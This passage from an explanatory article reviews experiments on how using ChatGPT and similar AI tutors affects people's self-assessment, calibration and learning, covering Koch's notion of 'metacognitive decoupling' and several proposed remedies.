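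Koch calls the result "metacognitive decoupling" and defines it by three conditions: output improves much more than understanding, people's opinion of themselves rises with the output, and calibration stagnates or gets worse. The paper only synthesizes other people's research, but the ChatGPT experiments allow a partial check.

- **Output and understanding.** Fernandes and colleagues did not test what people had learned. Koch relies here on a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised performance by 48% during practice but left students 17% worse than a comparison group in later tests without it.
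- **Opinion of oneself.** In the second ChatGPT experiment, people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 questions higher than people without it and estimated their scores 3.5 higher. This fits Koch's account closely if the estimate is about the joint work. But people's opinion of their unaided ability did not rise. In the first experiment, they expected to get 11.64 questions right without AI before the test, and afterwards thought they would have got 11.61.
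- **Calibration.** Overestimation was about the same with and without ChatGPT, so it stagnated rather than getting worse.

The second point matters most for deciding when to rely on an AI. After about 40 minutes with ChatGPT, people seem to have judged their own ability separately from the joint work. Months of daily use might blur the two, and so might feedback that praises the output without separating the person's part from the AI's. Koch also expects people with real expertise or regular outside feedback to be less affected, but the experiments did not test this.

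Koch's other main suggestion is that fluent explanations make people feel they understand. The evidence is an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which were right. That could help explain why people thought ChatGPT had got nearly 18 questions right when it averaged under 14.

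### The search for a remedy

No remedy in these experiments made people's estimates of AI-assisted work accurate. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions when offered a bonus for accurate estimates, and by 3.5 in the earlier experiment without one. These figures come from separate experiments, so the bonus may still have helped slightly. In the film experiments, penalties for wrong answers led people to consult the AI less, but their average confidence with AI barely changed (from 75.9 to 73.5 in Study 2).

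*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback intended to make people think about their own thinking. Its 704 participants were in five groups: no AI, AI alone, AI with the feedback, AI with a reward for effort, and AI with both. The feedback reduced how much people handed over to the AI but had no detectable effect on how well they predicted their score on a six-question final test. People with the feedback underestimated their scores by an average of 0.60 questions, compared with 0.53 for people with AI alone.

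People in every group underestimated themselves on average, so the feedback had no general overconfidence to correct. An average can hide errors in opposite directions, but the feedback did not improve discrimination either.

Other ideas remain proposals. Fernandes and colleagues suggest prompts to reflect after a task, displays of the AI's uncertainty, and the kind of confidence calibration that Ma and colleagues tested. According to Boyes (2025), the published version also suggests requiring users to explain an answer back before submitting it. This might expose answers that people copied without understanding, although they could also ask the chatbot for the explanation.

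Asking people to estimate their unaided score first might also help, by reminding them which part of the work is theirs. Participants in the first ChatGPT experiment all made this estimate, yet they still overestimated the joint score by 3.5 questions. No comparison group skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it reduced the error. It probably wouldn't eliminate the error, most of which seems to have come from overrating ChatGPT. Telling people that ChatGPT gets about 68% of such questions right would address that directly, but Fernandes and colleagues did not try it.
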